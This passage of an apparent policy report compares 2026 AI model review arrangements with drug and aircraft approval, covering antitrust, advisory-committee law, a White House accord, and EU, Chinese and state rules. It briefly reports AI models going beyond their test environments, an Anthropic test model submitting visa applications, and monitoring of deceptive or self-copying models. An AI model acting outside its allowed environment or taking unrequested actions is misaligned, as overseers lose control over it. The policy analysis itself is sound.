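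In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington narrowed the act further in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. The group's official members all worked for the government, but critics argued that energy executives had participated so fully that they were members in practice. The court held that an outsider counts as a member only if they have a vote or, where the group decides by consensus, a veto.

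The working group that the White House discussed in May 2026 would probably have fallen under the act if executives had voted on review procedures. It would also have looked poorly balanced if it had seats only for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and none for smaller developers, customers or independent researchers. Officials could have avoided the act by making themselves the only members and inviting executives to speak. The companies might then have had nearly as much influence with far less disclosure.

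The act probably did not cover the August meetings on the voluntary framework. The three companies had commented on the draft before officials went through it with a larger group, and nothing public suggests that this group had fixed membership or voted. The main argument that the act did apply is that the companies present reportedly agreed to the arrangement. The act would be more likely to apply if officials had asked the companies for a collective recommendation and kept meeting them for that purpose.

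The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI named using Trump's preferred term for the technology, raises a similar issue. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Its leaders are all officials, so the task force itself appears to be exempt.

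*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also run a working group on the September accord with AI companies. If company executives join the group and help make recommendations, the act could cover it. Clayton might then try to claim his office's exemption, but a critic could reply that the group belongs to the White House.

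The task force has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's council of science advisers. That council has long operated under the act, so outsiders should be able to follow at least part of its work.

### Rivals that agree on release dates

Antitrust law poses a separate problem when competitors take part in joint evaluations. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without further inquiry. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. Shared safety tests would normally fall under this more lenient standard. An agreement among rivals to delay their products is much riskier legally because it makes customers wait for better ones.

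On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs are seeking an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the loss they can prove.

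The case rests on public statements, and the complaint cites no internal documents. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that leaders of the other three companies responded the same day and that the plaintiffs treat those responses as acceptance. OpenAI's policy chief later confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. It is not obvious that executives who praise a proposal in public have made an agreement.

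The plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to slow down together for safety, though they accept that each may do so on its own. A good motive might not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

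E.O. 14409 carries less antitrust risk than the May working group might have, because each company deals with the government separately. If OpenAI waits 30 days at an agency's request, it has not made an agreement with Anthropic. But if both companies discuss their release dates at a White House meeting and then delay their releases, a plaintiff could argue that they made an agreement through the officials. The officials' presence would not protect the companies, because the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that informal government approval gave oil companies no immunity for a scheme to raise prices.

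Antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby the government together, even for a rule that would hurt a rival, and the *Buist* plaintiffs say they do not object to such lobbying. Three companies could therefore jointly ask the White House to require a 30-day review for every frontier model. They would face much more antitrust risk if they agreed among themselves to wait 30 days before releasing a model while the request was pending.

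### The debate over a waiver

Amodei recognised the problem in his essay, writing that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies could start without one. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as proof of intent. Other companies may now hesitate to ask in public whether a plan is legal.

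The companies seem unlikely to get an antitrust exemption soon. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). He is also one of the leaders of the AI task force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Companies have approached Congress and regulators for a "broad" exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one in his essay.

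Some critics think the companies do not need antitrust relief. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for it a ruse and proposes a way to hold safety talks without it. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, is less suspicious of the companies, but argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

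Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that suppress competition. But many wanted guidance from the FTC or the Justice Department, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure companies about the government, but customers could still sue.

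Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, because its defence also covers private suits. The attorney general must first consult the FTC's chair and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Ferguson's doubts could matter at that stage. Work under an approved agreement is also exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so using section 708 to solve the antitrust problem could reduce public access.

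### Federally funded centres as assessors

On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed adding an outside check to the NSA's decisions. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess models. These are non-profit or university-run organisations that do long-term technical work for the government. The candidates are:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
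- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

The centres have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the approval programme for cloud services. The federation admits that adding another assessor would take time and money, but thinks this would be manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

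This would help with technical mistakes. If a centre repeated a test and got a different score, the NSA's director would have to deal with the disagreement before designating the model. The check would do less to counter the NSA's interest in the models, because the Defense Department sponsors all four centres and the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre that depends on the department for most of its work may not want to tell it that a threshold is wrong. A panel that included an Energy Department laboratory or CAISI would be more independent of the NSA.

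The extra assessment could also lengthen a company's wait, because time spent on it before the designation would not count towards the 30-day limit on government access.

The federation also proposes that the standards institute, NIST, publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a water utility might qualify because of the service it provides. Published criteria of this kind would make favouritism easier to spot, but someone would still have to choose among the many utilities that qualified. Neither proposal would give a developer a right of appeal or make the framework public.

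### The September accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, deals with checks inside the companies. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking.
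2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

These checks cover much that a 30-day review of a finished model would miss, such as mistakes in training or unsafe use of a model by the company's own staff. They also cover biological and chemical risks, which the order's hacking test leaves out. The controls on unintended hacking address a problem that has already occurred, as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

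In early December the companies agreed to the first deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they have until 31 December to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a committee could meet in January before its company's audit is complete.

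The accord also does not specify who is qualified to audit or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or pay for an audit too narrow to cover the worst risks. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial ties and explain their methods, and independent reviewers to check the quality of their work. The gaps she describes are real, though her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from demand for accredited auditors.

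Auditors' access will matter as much as their qualifications. An auditor limited to public material would not have seen the examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Under the reported terms, auditors send their findings to the board committee. The terms do not mention publishing the findings, so customers may learn only that an audit took place.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, but its text allows for turning the measures into law later. Basu reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. In October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

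Emil Michael, a Defense Department under secretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and similar incidents. Early warnings could help officials protect other organisations. But Anthropic would be sending evidence of its own failures to an official in the department that has designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic would have more reason to report promptly if the system limited how the department could use the reports.

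The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, eleven days after the *Buist* plaintiffs sued over alleged coordination. Under antitrust law, the signatories can fairly safely agree on how to test a model but not on when each of them will release one, and the accord gives them no exemption.

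## How approval before sale works for medicines and aircraft

A company in the United States may not sell a new drug, or put a new type of airliner into service, until a federal agency has approved it. Both requirements are statutory pre-market review, and both agencies can refuse approval, a power that E.O. 14409 disclaims. Drug companies run their own trials and government scientists judge the results, while aircraft makers' employees can do some of the judging on the government's behalf.

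Eight questions help to compare these systems with the review of AI models:

- What triggers a review?
- Who must prove what?
- How long may it take?
- What does the regulator's silence mean?
- Can the regulator refuse?
- Can the company appeal?
- What does the public learn?
- Who pays?

### Thirty days before a drug trial

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models, describes how the deaths led to a 1938 law that made companies send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. A company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Congress ended that rule in 1962,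 after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad. Since then companies have needed the FDA's explicit approval and have had to prove that their drugs work.

A company can still start testing a drug on people without the FDA's explicit approval. It must first send the agency its laboratory results, details of how it makes the drug, and the design of the trial. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, the trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives these unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The FDA may do so if, for example, the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the volunteers, and it must give its reasons in writing. If the company asks the FDA to lift the hold, the agency must give a written decision within 30 days.

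The 30-day period in E.O. 14409 is similar in that the company may go ahead if officials say nothing. Unlike the FDA, however, AI testers who find a serious danger cannot impose a hold. The FDA's 30 days also come much earlier in development, before the first human trial, which usually involves a few dozen volunteers under medical supervision. The agency will see years of further evidence before the public can buy the drug, whereas AI testers examine a finished model that may reach millions of people within weeks.

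The order does not require the trusted partners who get an AI model early to report what the model does, so they are not equivalent to volunteers in a drug trial.

### Proof, refusal and fees

To sell a drug, a company files an application containing full reports of its trials, the proposed label and a description of its manufacturing. The FDA must refuse the application if the tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to tell. The law directs the FDA to judge safety by weighing benefits against risks, so it can approve a cancer drug with side effects that it would not accept in a headache pill.

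The company must also provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The amount of evidence required can change. In February 2026, two senior officials announced that the FDA would by default accept one such study plus confirmatory evidence (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

The company and the regulator do some of this work together. If a company makes a reasonable written request, the FDA must meet with the company to try to agree on the design and size of the main trials. Once testing begins, the agency can change an agreed design only if the company consents or the agency has identified a substantial scientific issue. Under E.O. 14409, an AI company has no similar opportunity to agree on the design of the tests, because the benchmark is classified.

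The FDA first takes 60 days to check that an application is complete. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to decide within ten months, or six if the drug has priority. The statute allows 180 days unless the company and the agency agree to more. If the FDA misses the date, the drug still can't be sold until it is approved. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency met its goal for 38 of 40 priority applications from the 2024 fiscal year and for 27 of the 29 standard applications that had been decided or were overdue.

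A refusal rarely ends an application. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, the FDA sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies and, when possible, recommending fixes. The company can withdraw the application, request a hearing, or resubmit, which starts a new review of two or six months. It can challenge a final refusal in a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the judges must accept the FDA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard applications from the 2024 fiscal year in the first round of review.

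Until recently the public learned little about the FDA's refusals. When the agency called for a new trial, companies did not disclose this about 40% of the time, according to the FDA. The agency began publishing its refusal letters in July 2025 and has since promised to release new ones promptly, with trade secrets removed. *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, a BioSpace article, cites analysts who say companies have become more open as a result, although redactions and unpublished meeting minutes still leave gaps.

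Drug companies pay for most of the FDA's drug review through fees. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* shows that the review used $1.36 billion in fees and $399 million in public money in 2025 and employed the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff. The fee for an application with clinical data is $4,600,753 in fiscal year 2027, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. That is nearly half of what Congress allowed CAISI for all of 2026.

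The FDA pools the fees, and a company owes the application fee on submission, whatever the result. Because dozens of companies pay, the agency can reject one company's application without endangering its own budget. An AI regulator funded in the same way would depend on perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, so each would have much more influence over the regulator.

### Aircraft makers who check their own work

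The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Major changes to existing designs also need its approval. The manufacturer must show that the design meets published safety standards, and it agrees with the FAA at the start on how it will do so. If a new feature falls outside the standards, the FAA can write special conditions for it. The FAA has no general deadline for deciding, and an airline cannot fly passengers in the new type until the type is certified.

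The FAA acknowledges that it lacks the resources to do all of this itself. The U.S. Code (2011) therefore lets it delegate examinations, tests, inspections and the issuing of certificates to qualified private people. The FAA may withdraw this authority at any time and for any reason. An organisation can also hold the authority, under a 2005 rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. When the organisation is a manufacturer, its employees act for the FAA while the company pays their salaries.

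Delegation is the closest equivalent in American law to a joint team of officials and company staff. The company's employees know the aircraft better than any outsider could, and they can work on it from the first drawings. In an AI version, OpenAI engineers might run the government's tests on an unreleased OpenAI model and certify the results. Delegation goes further than most proposals for joint testing because company staff can make decisions for the government, as well as help officials make them.

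### What the 737 MAX investigations found

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA had approved the MAX in 2017 as a change to a design it first certified in the 1960s.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know Boeing had made the system more powerful during development, although some of the agency's flight-test staff did.

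The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 found that several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that these employees had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

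Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Its main changes were:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer newly chooses to act for it.
- These employees get a safety adviser at the FAA whom they can contact directly.
- A manager who interferes with their work breaks the law.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's input.
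- For critical design features, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about how people will react before it delegates certain decisions.

These rules have not fully solved the problem. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that managers could still affect their pay and furlough ranking.

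The change to MCAS is the part of this history most relevant to AI, because AI companies also improve their models after testers get them. A law on joint testing could require companies to report such changes to the people who decide. It could also let officials choose which company employees take part and protect those employees from their managers. E.O. 14409 contains none of these rules, but it also gives company staff no official decision to make, so a biased tester could do less damage.

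The table compares the three systems on the eight questions:

| Question | New drugs | New aircraft types | AI models under E.O. 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Plan to sell a new drug | New design or major change | Hacking ability above a classified threshold, if the company takes part |
| Burden of proof | Company must show safety and effectiveness | Company must show that it meets the standards | Company need not prove anything |
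| Time | 180 days by statute; goals of 6 or 10 months after filing | No general deadline | Up to 30 days of access |
| Silence | No sale | No certificate | Company may release |
| Power to refuse | Yes | Yes | No |
| Appeal | Hearing, then a federal appeals court | Federal appeals court | None in the order |
| Publication | Decisions and redacted refusal letters | Standards and certificates; most company data stays private | Test and framework both unpublished |
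| Funding | Mostly company fees | Mostly public money; manufacturers pay their delegated staff | Existing agency budgets |

### Whether AI models can fit such a system

Regulators of drugs and aircraft can say fairly precisely what a company must show. A drug trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure is acceptable only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate that rate from the failure rates of parts. No comparable figure exists for an AI model that might help someone attack a power grid.

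The main difficulty with running more tests is the limited scope of the results, rather than the cost. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at an attack less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers would need to see it fail about 3,000 independent attempts in a row. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Britain's Zero Energy network, those attempts would cost about $500,000, much less than developing a frontier model. But the result would apply only to that network and that way of instructing the model, and real attackers would try others.

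The FAA can write special conditions for aircraft features that existing standards do not cover. It did this for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787 several years before the aircraft entered service, but still had to ground the American 787 fleet in 2013 after two battery failures, one of which caused a fire. Special conditions let a regulator approve something new before anyone has much experience with it, but their effectiveness depends on how well the regulator guesses what could go wrong.

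Approved drugs, like AI models, change after launch. In fiscal year 2024, the FDA received 129 original applications and 3,207 requests to change how a company makes an approved product. For 1,411 of those requests, the company needed approval before making the change. An AI regulator could likewise let companies make small updates freely and review only those that added a dangerous ability. It would be hard to tell in advance which updates need review, because even a small one can add abilities that its developers did not plan.

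The speed of AI development is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, whereas the FDA's target for reviewing a manufacturing change that needs prior approval is four months. A standard review of a new drug takes about a year from submission. At the rate Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow nearly sixfold in a year, so models reviewed that slowly would regularly be obsolete by the time they were approved.

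Approval is less useful for open-weight models because they can be copied after release. A company needs approval and a factory to sell a generic copy of a drug, but copying published weights requires neither. The regulator could prevent an American company from publishing weights, but it could not collect the copies later. FDA inspectors were able to do this in 1937 with the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous sulfanilamide. An American approval law also would not stop a foreign developer from publishing its own weights.

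Drug approval mainly protects the person who takes the drug, whereas a model that is good at hacking is likely to harm people who never used it. Drug law also addresses misuse, by controlling who gets the product. The FDA tells the Drug Enforcement Administration when a company applies to sell a drug that people might abuse, and can approve a dangerous drug on the condition that only certain doctors prescribe it. Anthropic likewise chose to offer Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Such controls are easier to enforce when a model runs on the company's own computers than when its weights are published.

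### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

The comparison goes back to Kevin Hassett's "FDA drug" remark of 6 May 2026. According to Bloomberg, he wanted an order to give everyone "a clear roadmap". White House chief of staff Susie Wiles reportedly played down his comments inside the administration (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). David Sacks responded on television that the real issue was foreign models, and that Chinese ones would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. When Trump signed the order on 2 June, Sacks pointed to its ban on new licensing to reassure people who feared it could become an "FDA for AI" (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026).

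Görgen, a Brazilian government policy specialist, rejects the comparison for different reasons. Congress created the FDA, its rules go through public comment, and companies can challenge its decisions in court, whereas the May draft would have given testing to an intelligence agency. He is right about those differences, but he overstates the FDA's openness when he says its evaluations are public, since many refusal letters stayed secret until 2025.

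Supporters of approval want companies to be required to produce evidence that a model is safe before customers and the public bear the risk. At present the developer knows most about a model and has the most to gain from releasing it. *Certified Safe* argues that frontier AI suits such a system because only a few companies build these models, and they build them in similar ways. Under its scheme, which borrows from the FAA, a company would need permission to start training a large model, and would then agree with the regulator on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. Because oversight would begin before training, it would also cover the period when staff use a model internally, which the 30-day review misses.

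The proposal cites the FAA's safety record, with only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and the proposal's publication in 2024. That figure excludes the two MAX crashes, which happened abroad, and predates a collision over Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025. Commercial flying is still extremely safe, but this is due to better training, maintenance and air traffic control as well as certification.

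Approval would also give companies procedural rights that they lack now. The FDA must normally hold a hearing before it takes a drug off the market. The health secretary can suspend approval immediately if there is an imminent hazard to public health, but must then offer the company an expedited hearing. Anthropic got no hearing before the June export controls took effect. Under an approval law, it would have known which standard it had to meet and where to appeal.

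Opponents can reply that nobody yet knows how to show that a model meets the requirements such a law would set. *Certified Safe* itself lists the requirements, and reliable experiments to test them, among its five main challenges. A strict regulator might approve almost nothing, while a lenient one would give the public false confidence. Delays would also keep useful models from people who need them, including hospitals looking for flaws in their own software. If Sacks was right about Chinese models, attackers could have comparable tools before a year-long American review ended. The wait would also be harder on small companies than on large ones.

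These objections are strong against a review as long as the FDA's, but weaker against a system based on its rule for drug trials. Congress could let a company release a model 30 days after submitting its safety tests unless officials imposed a hold, with written reasons and a quick decision on any objection. Most models would launch on schedule, and officials could still stop the exceptions. Sacks would presumably call this licensing, and the government could indeed block a release. Congress would also have to define the danger that justifies a hold. The FDA can draw on decades of toxicology to judge whether a drug poses an "unreasonable risk", but in June 2026 the government and Anthropic could not agree on how serious a single jailbreak was.

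## Laws and bills on evaluating AI models

No US federal statute requires a company to test a frontier model, or let anyone else test it, before release. European Union law requires testing, mostly by the company itself, and Chinese law requires a review before a chatbot opens to the public. California and New York have passed laws that mainly require disclosure. In Congress, three bills from late 2026 would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December.

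### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that harm from them could spread across the European market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's order. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as the number of users. The Commission also decides whether to accept a company's argument that its model is harmless despite its size.

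A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so the notice can be due while the model is still in training. The Commission may therefore learn of a model months before its launch, whereas under E.O. 14409 American officials learn of one when its developer chooses to tell them.

The company must then evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies that sign the code send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks by its release, or shortly afterwards in some cases. They also normally have outside evaluators test the model. Most of the relevant companies have signed,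 according to the Commission, although Meta declined. Open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt, although they reportedly are under the American framework.

The company does not need the AI Office's approval before sale. It decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it can launch without waiting for the office to read its report.

The Commission's powers mostly matter after that. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, explains. Since then it has been able to:

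- demand information and documents
- demand access to a model and evaluate it, with help from independent experts
- require the company to reduce a risk
- restrict a model's availability, or have the company withdraw or recall it
- impose fines.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with €30 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €900 million. Refusing access to a model can itself lead to a fine, so an American developer that sells in Europe can decline a test by its own government without legal penalty, but not a test by the Commission. A European recall would apply only in the EU, though, and a developer could avoid the rules by not offering the model there.

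The Commission calls compliance talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and planned to continue them after August and use its new powers only if they failed. No fine or recall of a general-purpose model had become public by early December 2026. The AI Office may lack the staff to use its powers often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the policy group Pour Demain found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

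The Digital Omnibus, the main attempt to amend the Act, leaves these powers largely unchanged. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 to delay the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Lawfare notes that this delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over the developers of general-purpose models.

### China's filing rules

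China's system is closer to approval before sale, but it mainly regulates the content that models produce. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most chatbots.

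To file, the company submits its assessment to the regulator's provincial office, and officials try out the model. The company cannot open the service to the public until the regulator accepts the filing. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services. A company that builds its product on a model the regulator has already accepted goes through a simpler registration.

Under a February 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from incitement to overthrow the government to ethnic discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. People checked the model's answers to a random 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. The 5% limit prevented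 a model from passing by refusing everything. A national standard replaced this document in November 2025.

Chinese companies thus get a published pass mark, which E.O. 14409 does not give American companies. But the figures measure content, so a model could meet them all and still be very good at breaking into networks. The 2024 standard tells companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

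The measures also exempt research and services that are not open to the public in mainland China, so a developer can use a powerful model internally, or sell it only abroad, without filing. Because the measures regulate services, they do not clearly apply to a company that only publishes a model's weights.

### California, New York and other states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and disclosing how far outside evaluators took part. A company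 could comply by reporting that no outsiders had tested the model.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A bad result in a planned test generally does not count as an incident. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but no official approves models. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

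The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also forbade releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version dropped the ban. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

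Massachusetts may go further by requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate passed this requirement in July as part of an economic development bill (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The House passed its own version of the bill, 148–2, without the requirement. Negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed by 3 December, and the bill dies if they do not finish by 5 January 2027.

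### Bills in Congress that require testing

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a licensing system for advanced AI. According to a summary from the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, an independent body would license developers on conditions including tests before deployment. On 29 September 2025 the two senators introduced a more modest bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would make testing compulsory but would not require a model to pass.

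The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme that includes classified tests and red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. A company that did not comply could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation.

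After the tests, the department would give the company a formal report on the risks. The company could release the model regardless of the results, because the bill bans release only if the company fails to take part. Hawley and Blumenthal meant the programme to supply evidence for stronger rules. Within 360 days, the department would recommend a permanent system to Congress, possibly including licences. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

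Its threshold would be hard to update. The department could propose a new definition, but both houses would have to approve it in a joint resolution that became law. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, although the European Parliament and member states can object.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A broader draft from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, includes a title with the same section headings as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, on the "obligation to participate" and an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program".

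H.R. 6356, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would also require evaluation before deployment, but for discrimination. It covers algorithms that affect decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. If harm were plausible, the developer would need an independent auditor to examine the algorithm before deployment. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce this requirement but would not approve each product. The bill could apply to a hiring tool built on a frontier model, but not to the underlying model's hacking ability.

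### Bills that rely on outside auditors

In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists its main frontier provisions as transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification organisations.

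A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a private auditor, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough, then report to CAISI. CAISI would license the auditors and could revoke a licence if an auditor lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Licensing partly addresses the conflict of interest in letting a company choose and pay its auditor. But the draft would also protect auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, which removes one reason to be careful.

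The draft would also give CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, about ten times what Congress allowed it for 2026. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. Companies would not need official approval for their models, but they would have to publish a report on a model's risks when they released it. Federal or state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction or fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.

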